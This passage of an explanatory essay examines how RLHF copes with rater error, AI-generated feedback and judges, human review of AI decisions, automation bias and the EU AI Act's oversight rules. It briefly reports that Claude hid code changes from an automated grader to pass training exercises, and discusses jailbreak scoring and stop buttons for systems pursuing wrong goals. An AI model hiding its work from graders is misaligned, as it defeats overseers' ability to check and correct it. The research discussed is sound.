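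Neither argument is decisive, because an error model can allow for people who have no view and for a tendency to be lenient. A stronger argument, from the paper's appendix, is that a single answer can't show which explanation is right.

Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 70 choose A. At least three different groups of people could produce that vote.

| The 100 raters | First vote | Share giving the same answer when asked again |
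|---|---|---|
| All lean towards A and pick it 70% of the time | 70–30 | 58% |
| 40 firmly prefer A, 60 have no view and pick at random | 70–30 | 70% |
| 70 firmly prefer A, 30 firmly prefer B | 70–30 | 100% |

Ordinary RLHF would infer the same reward gap in all three cases. No error model could do better from the first vote alone, however many parameters it had. Asking people the same question again distinguishes the cases, provided they don't just remember their first answer. Repeated questions and error models therefore complement each other, and the objection succeeds only if developers collect repeated answers.

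The table also shows when non-attitudes matter. In the middle row, A still wins, because random answers shrink the reward gap without reversing it. But if B is longer and 85% of the people without a view pick it for that reason, A loses 49 to 51, even though everyone with an opinion prefers A. It gets 40 votes from the people who prefer it and only 9 from those without a view.

### When consistent raters disagree

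The last row of the table involves no error. Each rater is consistent, but they want different things, so testing for self-contradiction would find nothing to remove. A standard reward model still has to give each output a single score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents when ratings depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They proved that fitting the standard choice rule then ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over all of them. The proof assumes unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any output any score.

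The Borda winner can be an option that most people would reject in favour of another. Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question directly, answer it with heavy caveats, or refuse. Raters fall into two groups:

- 60% prefer the direct answer, then the caveated one, then the refusal.
- 40% prefer the caveated answer, then the refusal, then the direct one.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda score |
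|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Caveated | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The caveated answer wins, although 60% of people prefer the direct one. With beta at 1, the best-fitting reward for the caveated answer is about 0.3 points higher than for the direct answer, so the reward model would predict that 58% of people prefer the caveated answer, when only 40% do. The direct answer would have won if the refusal had not been an option.

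One could defend this outcome as a compromise, since nobody ranks the caveated answer last. But the rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% falsely rank the caveated answer last, its score falls to 40%, the refusal's rises to 50%, and the direct answer wins with 60%.

A different problem arises when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and minus 1 point to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2 points per user, but 80% of users vote against it. If it were worth only 1 point to the minority, the average would fall to minus 0.6, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general,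 no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone. However, pooling ranks outputs correctly by average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise that is equally strong for every output.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the mixture even though the training data didn't show which criterion each rater had used. The outputs explained 53% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each half separately.

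They also tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. One version of the new method cut this to 13% by judging each response by the low end of its range, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. When the same version didn't use the low end, the rate was 32%, worse than the standard model. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the figures only show how the reward models scored responses.

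A developer who knows which instructions each rater had can avoid the problem more simply by recording those instructions and training separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Preferences that are collected separately still have to be combined. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody gains by lying if a separate majority vote settles each choice between two responses, assuming that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same known features. A majority vote also ignores how much people care, so it would still drop the Pell Grant information.

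### Changing the question

Developers can also try to get answers that are easier to interpret. The choice rule assumes that raters compare how good two outputs are, but "good" can mean several things. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a poor decision with an excellent outcome. A rater who judges outcomes will disagree with one who judges decisions, and a system that assumes the wrong criterion will draw the wrong conclusion from a rater's answer.

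Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get raters to judge the way a preference model assumes they do, instead of changing the model. Volunteers learned how a delivery game is scored, with a vehicle losing a point per move and gaining 50 for reaching its destination, and then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers wanted some volunteers to judge by the points collected along the route and others by the quality of the driving decisions.

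Displaying the relevant number beside each route worked for both groups, but it requires knowing the true rewards, which RLHF is meant to learn. Training people to calculate the number also worked, with ten people per group. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the training to judge by points carried over. They suspect that calculating decision quality tired people out.

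The easiest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards judging by points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. These groups had nine people each, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

In one case, people trained to judge by points did so, but the system learned a poorer reward function from their answers than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to limits on what such answers can reveal. Getting people to follow a choice rule helps only if the answers it leads to contain the information the system needs.

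Raters also differ in what they expect from the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives less than perfectly, following that preference may send it over the edge. The rater has overestimated the car's ability, even though they made no slip in choosing and their preference may be perfectly stable.

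In simulations, training usually worked best when the simulated rater's belief about the agent's clumsiness was accurate. Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect real people's choices. Participants watched a video of a car driving safely, a video of it crashing, or no video, then compared fast and cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis covered 138 of 259 participants and used only answers given with extreme confidence, so it provides little evidence about hesitant raters.

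The researchers recommend showing raters what the current AI system can do before asking for their preferences. They acknowledge that a developer could use this to manipulate raters, by hiding crashes to get the ratings it wants. To guard against this, they propose choosing demonstrations that represent the system's actual behaviour.

Some problems come from how the criteria are worded. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the questions won't reveal the difference. The researchers suggest giving raters concrete examples and asking about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately.

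D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth extend this criticism to RLHF as a whole in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026). They argue that RLHF is partly survey research and falls short of that field's standards on whether questions measure what they claim to, which population the raters represent, and how answers are combined and interpreted. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements, so agreement among raters may reflect the instructions more than shared values. D'Alonzo and colleagues also reviewed OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and concluded that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well their systems reflect a range of views. They make a good case for documenting RLHF like a survey, but they don't establish that better surveys would produce better AI models.

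### What screening throws away

Deleting answers can lose much more information than asking better questions does, because a genuine preference can fail a consistency test. Under the standard choice rule with beta set to 1, a rater facing a reward gap of 1 picks the better output 73% of the time, and so repeats an earlier answer only 61% of the time. A filter that requires stable answers would flag this rater, even though the rater is behaving exactly as RLHF assumes. It would also remove many close calls, and Laidlaw's results suggest that these reveal the most about how people weigh competing goals.

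Screening would also lose some reliable raters by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true rate of self-agreement is 80% has about a 9% chance of scoring below 70%. A cut-off strict enough to exclude most unreliable raters would therefore also discard many reliable ones.

Replacing the raters who fail the test is not straightforward either, because developers can't pick reliable ones in advance from their profiles. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied gradually across raters, with no distinct group of bad ones, and traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the variation. This makes a filter less likely to exclude one demographic group, although with only 97 raters, small differences could have gone unnoticed. A filter could still remove a more lenient point of view, because the consistent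 raters were stricter about harm.

A consistency test can miss the most damaging errors. A rater who always prefers the longer answer will choose it again next week. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for a valid answer but doesn't guarantee one.

Repeated questions may therefore be best used to flag doubtful answers, leaving the decision about their weight until later. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the ratings in a 10,000-rating project would add about $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also advise letting raters say they are unsure and tracking how often they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered a "can't tell" option but left those answers out of their analysis. Including them would have allowed a check on whether people who chose "can't tell" also contradicted themselves more often, which would help to distinguish raters with no view from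 raters facing a close choice.

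## The case for handing the rating to AI

Error models, filters and better questions all still rely on people to supply the labels. Many developers would rather replace those people with AI, arguing that human ratings cost too much, arrive too late and contain too many mistakes to remain the main training signal.

Human ratings are expensive and can become outdated. According to Lambert, a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, and developers have to discard more of the early deliveries than the later ones because of quality problems. Ratings help most when they compare outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer who changes the model mid-contract may end up paying for less useful ratings.

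In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, while an AI model with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The workers had no special skill in fact-checking, and the researchers took the correct answers from higher-quality human raters, so the result doesn't show that AI would be more accurate than careful human raters.

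### Ways to replace the rater

AI feedback means rankings or scores produced by an AI model instead of a human rater. Anthropic introduced an early version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. In the first stage, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers train a reward model on these picks and use it as in RLHF. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that the reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences.

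That mixture couldn't show whether AI feedback alone could match human feedback, so Lee and colleagues compared the two. For summaries, their AI rater read a text and two candidates and wrote out its reasoning about which was better. The researchers then recorded the probabilities it gave to answering "1" and "2". They asked again with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the results, because AI raters tend to favour an answer for its position. They trained a reward model on the averaged probabilities and then followed the usual RLHF steps.

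When people judged the finished models, they preferred the one trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. They rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI feedback, 76% from the one trained on human feedback and 64% from the one trained on neither. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

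The AI rater matched human choices on 78% of summary pairs, slightly above the 73–77% at which people matched one another. But the researchers had kept only pairs on which people felt confident, so this comparison is biased in the AI rater's favour. A much smaller AI rater matched people only 63% of the time, yet people preferred the model trained on its ratings over the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the larger rater. This is plausibly because many of the small rater's extra errors were random and averaged out.

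Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. For each new answer, the AI rater gave a probability to every score from 1 to 10, and the average score, weighted by those probabilities, became the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over summaries from a model trained with the same rater and a reward model. The researchers suspect that a reward model goes out of date as the model being trained changes.

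Some tasks need no judge. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests, and award 1 point for success and 0 for failure. Liu and colleagues call these verifiable rewards. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with g. A program can check the letters but not whether the poem is good. A model can also learn to satisfy the check without doing the work. Anthropic (2026) reported that in some training exercises, to pass, Claude hid changes to code from the automated grader.

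Rubrics extend this approach to answers that no program can check. Someone writes a list of criteria for each task. For a question about chest pain, the list might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for asking about other symptoms, and deduct 3 for stating a diagnosis with certainty. An AI judge decides which criteria apply to the answer, and the total becomes the reward. The judge answers several narrow questions instead of one vague one, much as Ghafouri and colleagues recommended for human raters.

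### What the laboratories disclose

According to Lambert, outsiders don't know the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models. Apart from preference data, he reports, developers now pay people mainly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

In October 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that developers use human input to train AI raters and human judgements to evaluate them. They expected that this might continue even if AI raters did all the rating during training.

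Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, from January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and the company says it plays "a crucial role" in training. Training on documents involves no ratings, and Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training on AI-written documents about the constitution, or on AI-written stories about admirable AIs, improved alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

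Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (23 July 2026) lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 5, but does not specify whether people or AI models supplied the preferences. It also lists synthetic data from AI models and says that training may include chats that users report through feedback buttons. These disclosures are consistent with a large role for principles and AI-generated data, but they do not show that human ratings are no longer used.

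### How well AI judges match experts

Two judges will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two answers win equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

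In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine providers. On chatbot answers that human experts had compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51, the highest of any judge. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, cannot explain one this large if the labels are as evenly balanced as they report. The 85% leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa probably includes them, so AI judges may often pick a winner where experts see none.

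Other recent comparisons cover narrower tasks. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked an AI judge against five experts, and *LexRubric* (2026) checked one against three legal experts. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the judge used in training with two of the paper's authors.

| What the AI judge assessed | Sample | Agreement | Kappa |
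|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct answer (Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 350 items | 96% | 0.84 |
| Validity of attempts to find scientific laws (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*) | 135 examples | 92% | 0.82 |
| Rubric items for reasoning tasks (*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*) | 664 items | 89% | 0.76 |
| Rubric items for legal tasks (*LexRubric*) | 50 tasks | 79% | 0.59 |
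| General chatbot answers (Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2,391 comparisons | 85%, without ties | 0.51 |

Pairs of experts judging the validity of scientific laws agreed with kappas of 0.82 to 0.91, so the AI judge did about as well as the pair who agreed least.

AI judges tend to do worse when the criteria are subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three people. On task quality, agreement between the AI judges and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people, but on two more subjective criteria it was only 58% and 66% as high. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies with agreement rates between 66% and 96% and a median of 83%. An agreement rate can depend heavily on which human answer counts as correct. One judge in the review, for example, matched at least one expert 83% of the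 time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

*BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a human reviewer in German law, using one expert's grades as the reference. The model passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by AI models. An AI judge used in training mostly rates AI-written answers, so its agreement with experts on human writing may overstate how well it will do there.

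### The AI judges' own errors

Many AI judges favour an answer because of its position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges tested. Developers can cancel much of this bias by showing the judge both orders, as Lee and colleagues did. Length seems to bias AI judges less than it biases human raters. Across all 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning, although they tested only one set of instructions.

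Using several AI judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items came with labels from 100 people each, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. To measure how many independent votes the panel was worth, he used

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

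where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could never raise this above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli's figure for human annotators was 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours people, because their own majority defined the right answer, and some of the models' shared "errors" may be the majority's mistakes. Still, agreement among nine AI judges gives a developer much less evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would.

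### Where the human errors go

The main objection to AI feedback is that it still relies on human input, because people write the principles and rubrics. Coyne explains that in Constitutional AI, the model then interprets those principles using its training text, which may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit their biases and inconsistencies. Lee and colleagues also warn that training on AI feedback may amplify the AI rater's existing biases.

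This reply is right about where the signal comes from, but AI judges make some human errors much less often. They don't get tired or rush because they're paid per item. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which AI judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time when the randomness of their output was set to zero. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were far less consistent, although the tasks differed. AI judges can also look up information they lack, as Jain and colleagues' model did by searching the web for every claim.

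Biases that most people share are more likely to survive in AI judges, and they become harder to notice. When human raters are biased, some of them usually disagree, which can give a developer a clue. An AI judge that has absorbed the same bias may give the same verdict every time, and so may other AI judges. Norman and colleagues found two judges that would have scored excellently on a consistency test, because they repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, even though they strongly favoured answers in one position.

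AI judges can also hide the lack of a preference. A person who doesn't prefer either of two greetings may say so, or may answer differently next week. An AI judge that must choose A or B will always pick one, and if it is very consistent, its choice will look like a firm preference.

Genuine disagreement can disappear in the same way. *EuroExec* (2026) had an AI judge score answers to executives' decision problems. Its scores correlated better with human scores than human raters' scores did with each other. But the judge rated the best models too high and the worst too low, which strengthened the correlation. It also failed to capture the range of human opinion.

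Written principles can sometimes work better than a vote. Most of the college chatbot's users voted against including the Pell Grant information, but the AI judge would keep it if a principle required including information that a few users badly need. That choice would also be open to objections from anyone who could read the principle.

However, one person's mistake in a rubric affects every answer the rubric scores, whereas a tired rater misjudges one comparison at a time. A developer can correct the rubric and rescore all the answers without hiring anyone, but only after somebody notices the mistake. Handing the rating to AI therefore replaces many scattered errors with fewer, more systematic ones. This is a change for the better if people check the AI judge against careful human ratings, especially on the kinds of AI-written answers it will score, but a change for the worse if they trust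 it because it is consistent.

### People rating with AI help

One compromise is to keep people as raters but give them AI assistance. The AI might list flaws in an answer. In an arrangement called debate, two AI models might instead argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. Earlier results were mixed. Jain and colleagues cite an AI critic that found flaws better than individual people did, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics can also invent problems.

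Jain and colleagues had more success by dividing the work. Their AI fact-checker assessed each sentence up to 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. They accepted the AI's verdict when confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 71.3%.

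Next, they tested different kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. Showing them only search results and quotations from web pages worked better. Individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict, which people weren't shown, was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. A one-round debate brought no improvement.

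| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people on difficult sentences | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| AI, with evidence-assisted people on difficult sentences | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Assisted people beat both the AI and unassisted people on the difficult sentences. The combination beat both on the full set, but the researchers did not test assisted people on every sentence.

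Part of the gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters working without help reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. In that round, showing raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

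Dividing the work this way also limits overall accuracy. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, leaving about 125 confident mistakes that human raters had no chance to correct. Even perfect human ratings on the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. To catch the remaining mistakes, a developer would have to send human raters some of the sentences on which the AI was confident.

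Debate did better in an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Combining the choices of several people who had read a debate, and giving more weight to confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

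These people still did worse than AI judges that had seen no debate. GPT-5.2 scored 85% on the same kind of question before reading debates and 90% after, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The comparison is unfair to people, because the researchers balanced the human groups so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and these AI judges had no such handicap. Even so, the experiment shows that debate improves human judgement, but not that a person assisted by debate can outperform an AI judge working alone.

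## The case for keeping fallible humans in charge

Debate made people better judges, but AI models working alone still did better. If accuracy were the only reason to keep people in the loop, the case for them would weaken as AI improved. Many people who want humans in charge have other reasons, which depend on the rater's role.

### Three jobs for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles for human raters. In the extension role, raters stand in for the designers and answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. In the evidence role, they tell the designers something they don't know, such as whether a medical claim is true or whether the public would find a joke offensive. In the authority role, their answer gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, even if nobody can show that it is correct. Coyne compares raters in this role to a small legislature.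 Only a random or representative group has this authority, and only if the developer has agreed to be bound by it.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | When designers may overrule them | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Compare their answers with the designers' | Whenever the designers disagree | An answer the designers wouldn't give |
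| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether they agree with one another | When there is better evidence | A false answer |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Don't expect agreement, since the public disagrees too | When there is better evidence | Misreporting what the public thinks |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement with anyone | Not just because they disagree | A slip, or a view no reasonable person could hold |

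The last column follows from Coyne's account and matters most for anyone who wants to correct human mistakes. Suppose a user asks a chatbot who won the 2020 US presidential election, and a rater thinks it should decline to answer. If the rater's role is to extend the designers' judgement and the designers disagree, the rater is wrong. If the rater is there as evidence of public opinion, the rater's view is one data point. If the rater sits on a panel with authority, the designers can't discard that view just because they think it's mistaken.

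Modelling human error therefore works best when people's answers serve as evidence. Bayes' rule uses an answer to infer something unknown, but on a question of authority there may be nothing to infer. Slips are still errors, because a panel member who presses the wrong button hasn't expressed a choice. But if the panel was misinformed, the appropriate remedy is to inform its members and ask again, because calculating what they would have said replaces their judgment with the developer's model. Screening a panel with authority would also take votes away from the members it removed, who would mostly be lenient raters under the consistency filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested.

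Coyne finds all three roles in published work, often mixed together. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. OpenAI was fairly consistent, but it also instructed raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless without explaining whose standard to apply. If some raters apply company policy and others their own conscience, they will disagree for reasons unrelated to the outputs. It is worse when a developer advertises its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while selecting them for agreement with itself. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because the developer appears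 to have passed on responsibility that it still holds.

Coyne recommends the authority role for political controversies, where reasonable people persistently disagree and the answer affects everyone, but not for everything. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, so the most reliable judges should answer it. The chatbot's tone is largely for the company to decide.

This supports a narrower conclusion than "keep humans in the loop". Few rater pools are representative, so most of today's raters couldn't claim authority even on political questions. People can also exercise authority without rating outputs. For example, Coyne discusses a variation on Constitutional AI in which a representative group chooses the principles and an AI model applies them.

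### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

People often accept a decision they think is wrong if the right people made it fairly. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people should comply with a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because courts pick jurors at random. An AI judge might be better at finding the truth, but it would lack the legitimacy that comes from random selection. This argument is strongest for decisions that bind people who never agreed to them, and weak when someone asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

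Supporters of human control also want someone to be accountable for harm, which can conflict with legitimacy. When designers have the last word, they clearly remain responsible for what the system does, but the more they defer to a panel, the more easily they can say the panel decided. Someone who mainly wants to hold a company accountable might therefore prefer the extension role, despite its elitism, to the authority role.

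Humans are also needed to stop a system that is pursuing the wrong goal. A hiring system might predict very accurately which applicants will stay longest, and do so by marking down women who seem likely to have children. A manager who is much worse at predicting who will stay can still see that this is wrong and switch the system off. Tests of predictive accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The last argument is that the model of human error can itself be wrong. If a system mistakes a rater who errs 10% of the time for one who errs 90% of the time, it will reverse every answer and be right only 10% of the time. When the rater objects, the system will reverse the objection too. A stop button protects people against this only if pressing it stops the system regardless of what the system infers about the person who pressed it. The drawback is that the system will also stop when that person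 is wrong.

### When people review machines

All four arguments hold even if people make mistakes, but they fail if people just approve whatever the machine proposes. A panel has no authority in practice if it never rejects a proposal, and a stop button protects people only if someone presses it. The tendency to rely too much on a machine's output is called automation bias.

In a policy brief, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants could neither spot an algorithm's wrong recommendations nor improve on them. Walter concludes that human monitors are worth using only in cases where someone has shown that they prevent harm.

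In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people can't do the job these policies give them. One practical reason, according to his comments in the Financial Times, reproduced in the university's Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), is that overseers have many cases and tight schedules. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. On his account, adding a person can also weaken accountability, because the blame tends to fall on the junior official who approved the recommendation instead of the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that built it.

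*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on how people and AI perform together. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the team did worse.

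| Human–AI team compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people who saw the AI's prediction reached only 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

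Simple arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Let a be the share of AI decisions that are right, f the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns, and h the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer fixes. Then

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Review improves accuracy only if h/f is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy and h and f are the shares of its wrong and right decisions that the reviewer overturns. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The people classifying birds easily exceeded this ratio, since reaching 90% accuracy required fixing at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. A reviewer who fixes half of that AI's mistakes still lowers accuracy if they overturn slightly more than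 0.5% of its correct decisions. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews than the birds.

This calculation treats all mistakes alike, but advocates of a stop button don't. Suppose reviewers needlessly block 100 decisions at a cost of $1,000 each, and have a 50% chance of catching a hidden fault that would cost $10 million. Review pays for itself if the chance of such a fault is above 2%. If automation bias cuts the reviewers' chance of catching it to 5%, the chance of a fault has to be above 20%. Averages like those of Vaccaro and colleagues therefore can't show that human oversight isn't worth its cost, but the deference to AI that explains some of them does make oversight less valuable.

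The experiments may also have given people little chance to perform well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The paper's August 2026 version reports that teams given AI explanations but no such feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31), while teams given both did better (g = +0.30). The positive estimate rests on 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so another difference between them may explain the result. Berger and colleagues also cite an argument that many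 experiments left out information that even an ideal decision-maker would need to find the right answer.

### The European rule

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

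Knowing about automation bias is only a modest defence against it. Someone who knows about the bias but has three minutes per case may still approve whatever the system recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts responsibility mainly on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the Act's awareness requirement to be hard to enforce.

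For systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces, Article 14 goes further and requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 16%. But if each rejects 10% of true matches, requiring two confirmations loses 19% of them. Much of the benefit also disappears if both reviewers defer to the same confidence score. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

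None of this binds companies yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, and took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law's third annex and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore still lack an agreed account of adequate oversight.

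### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

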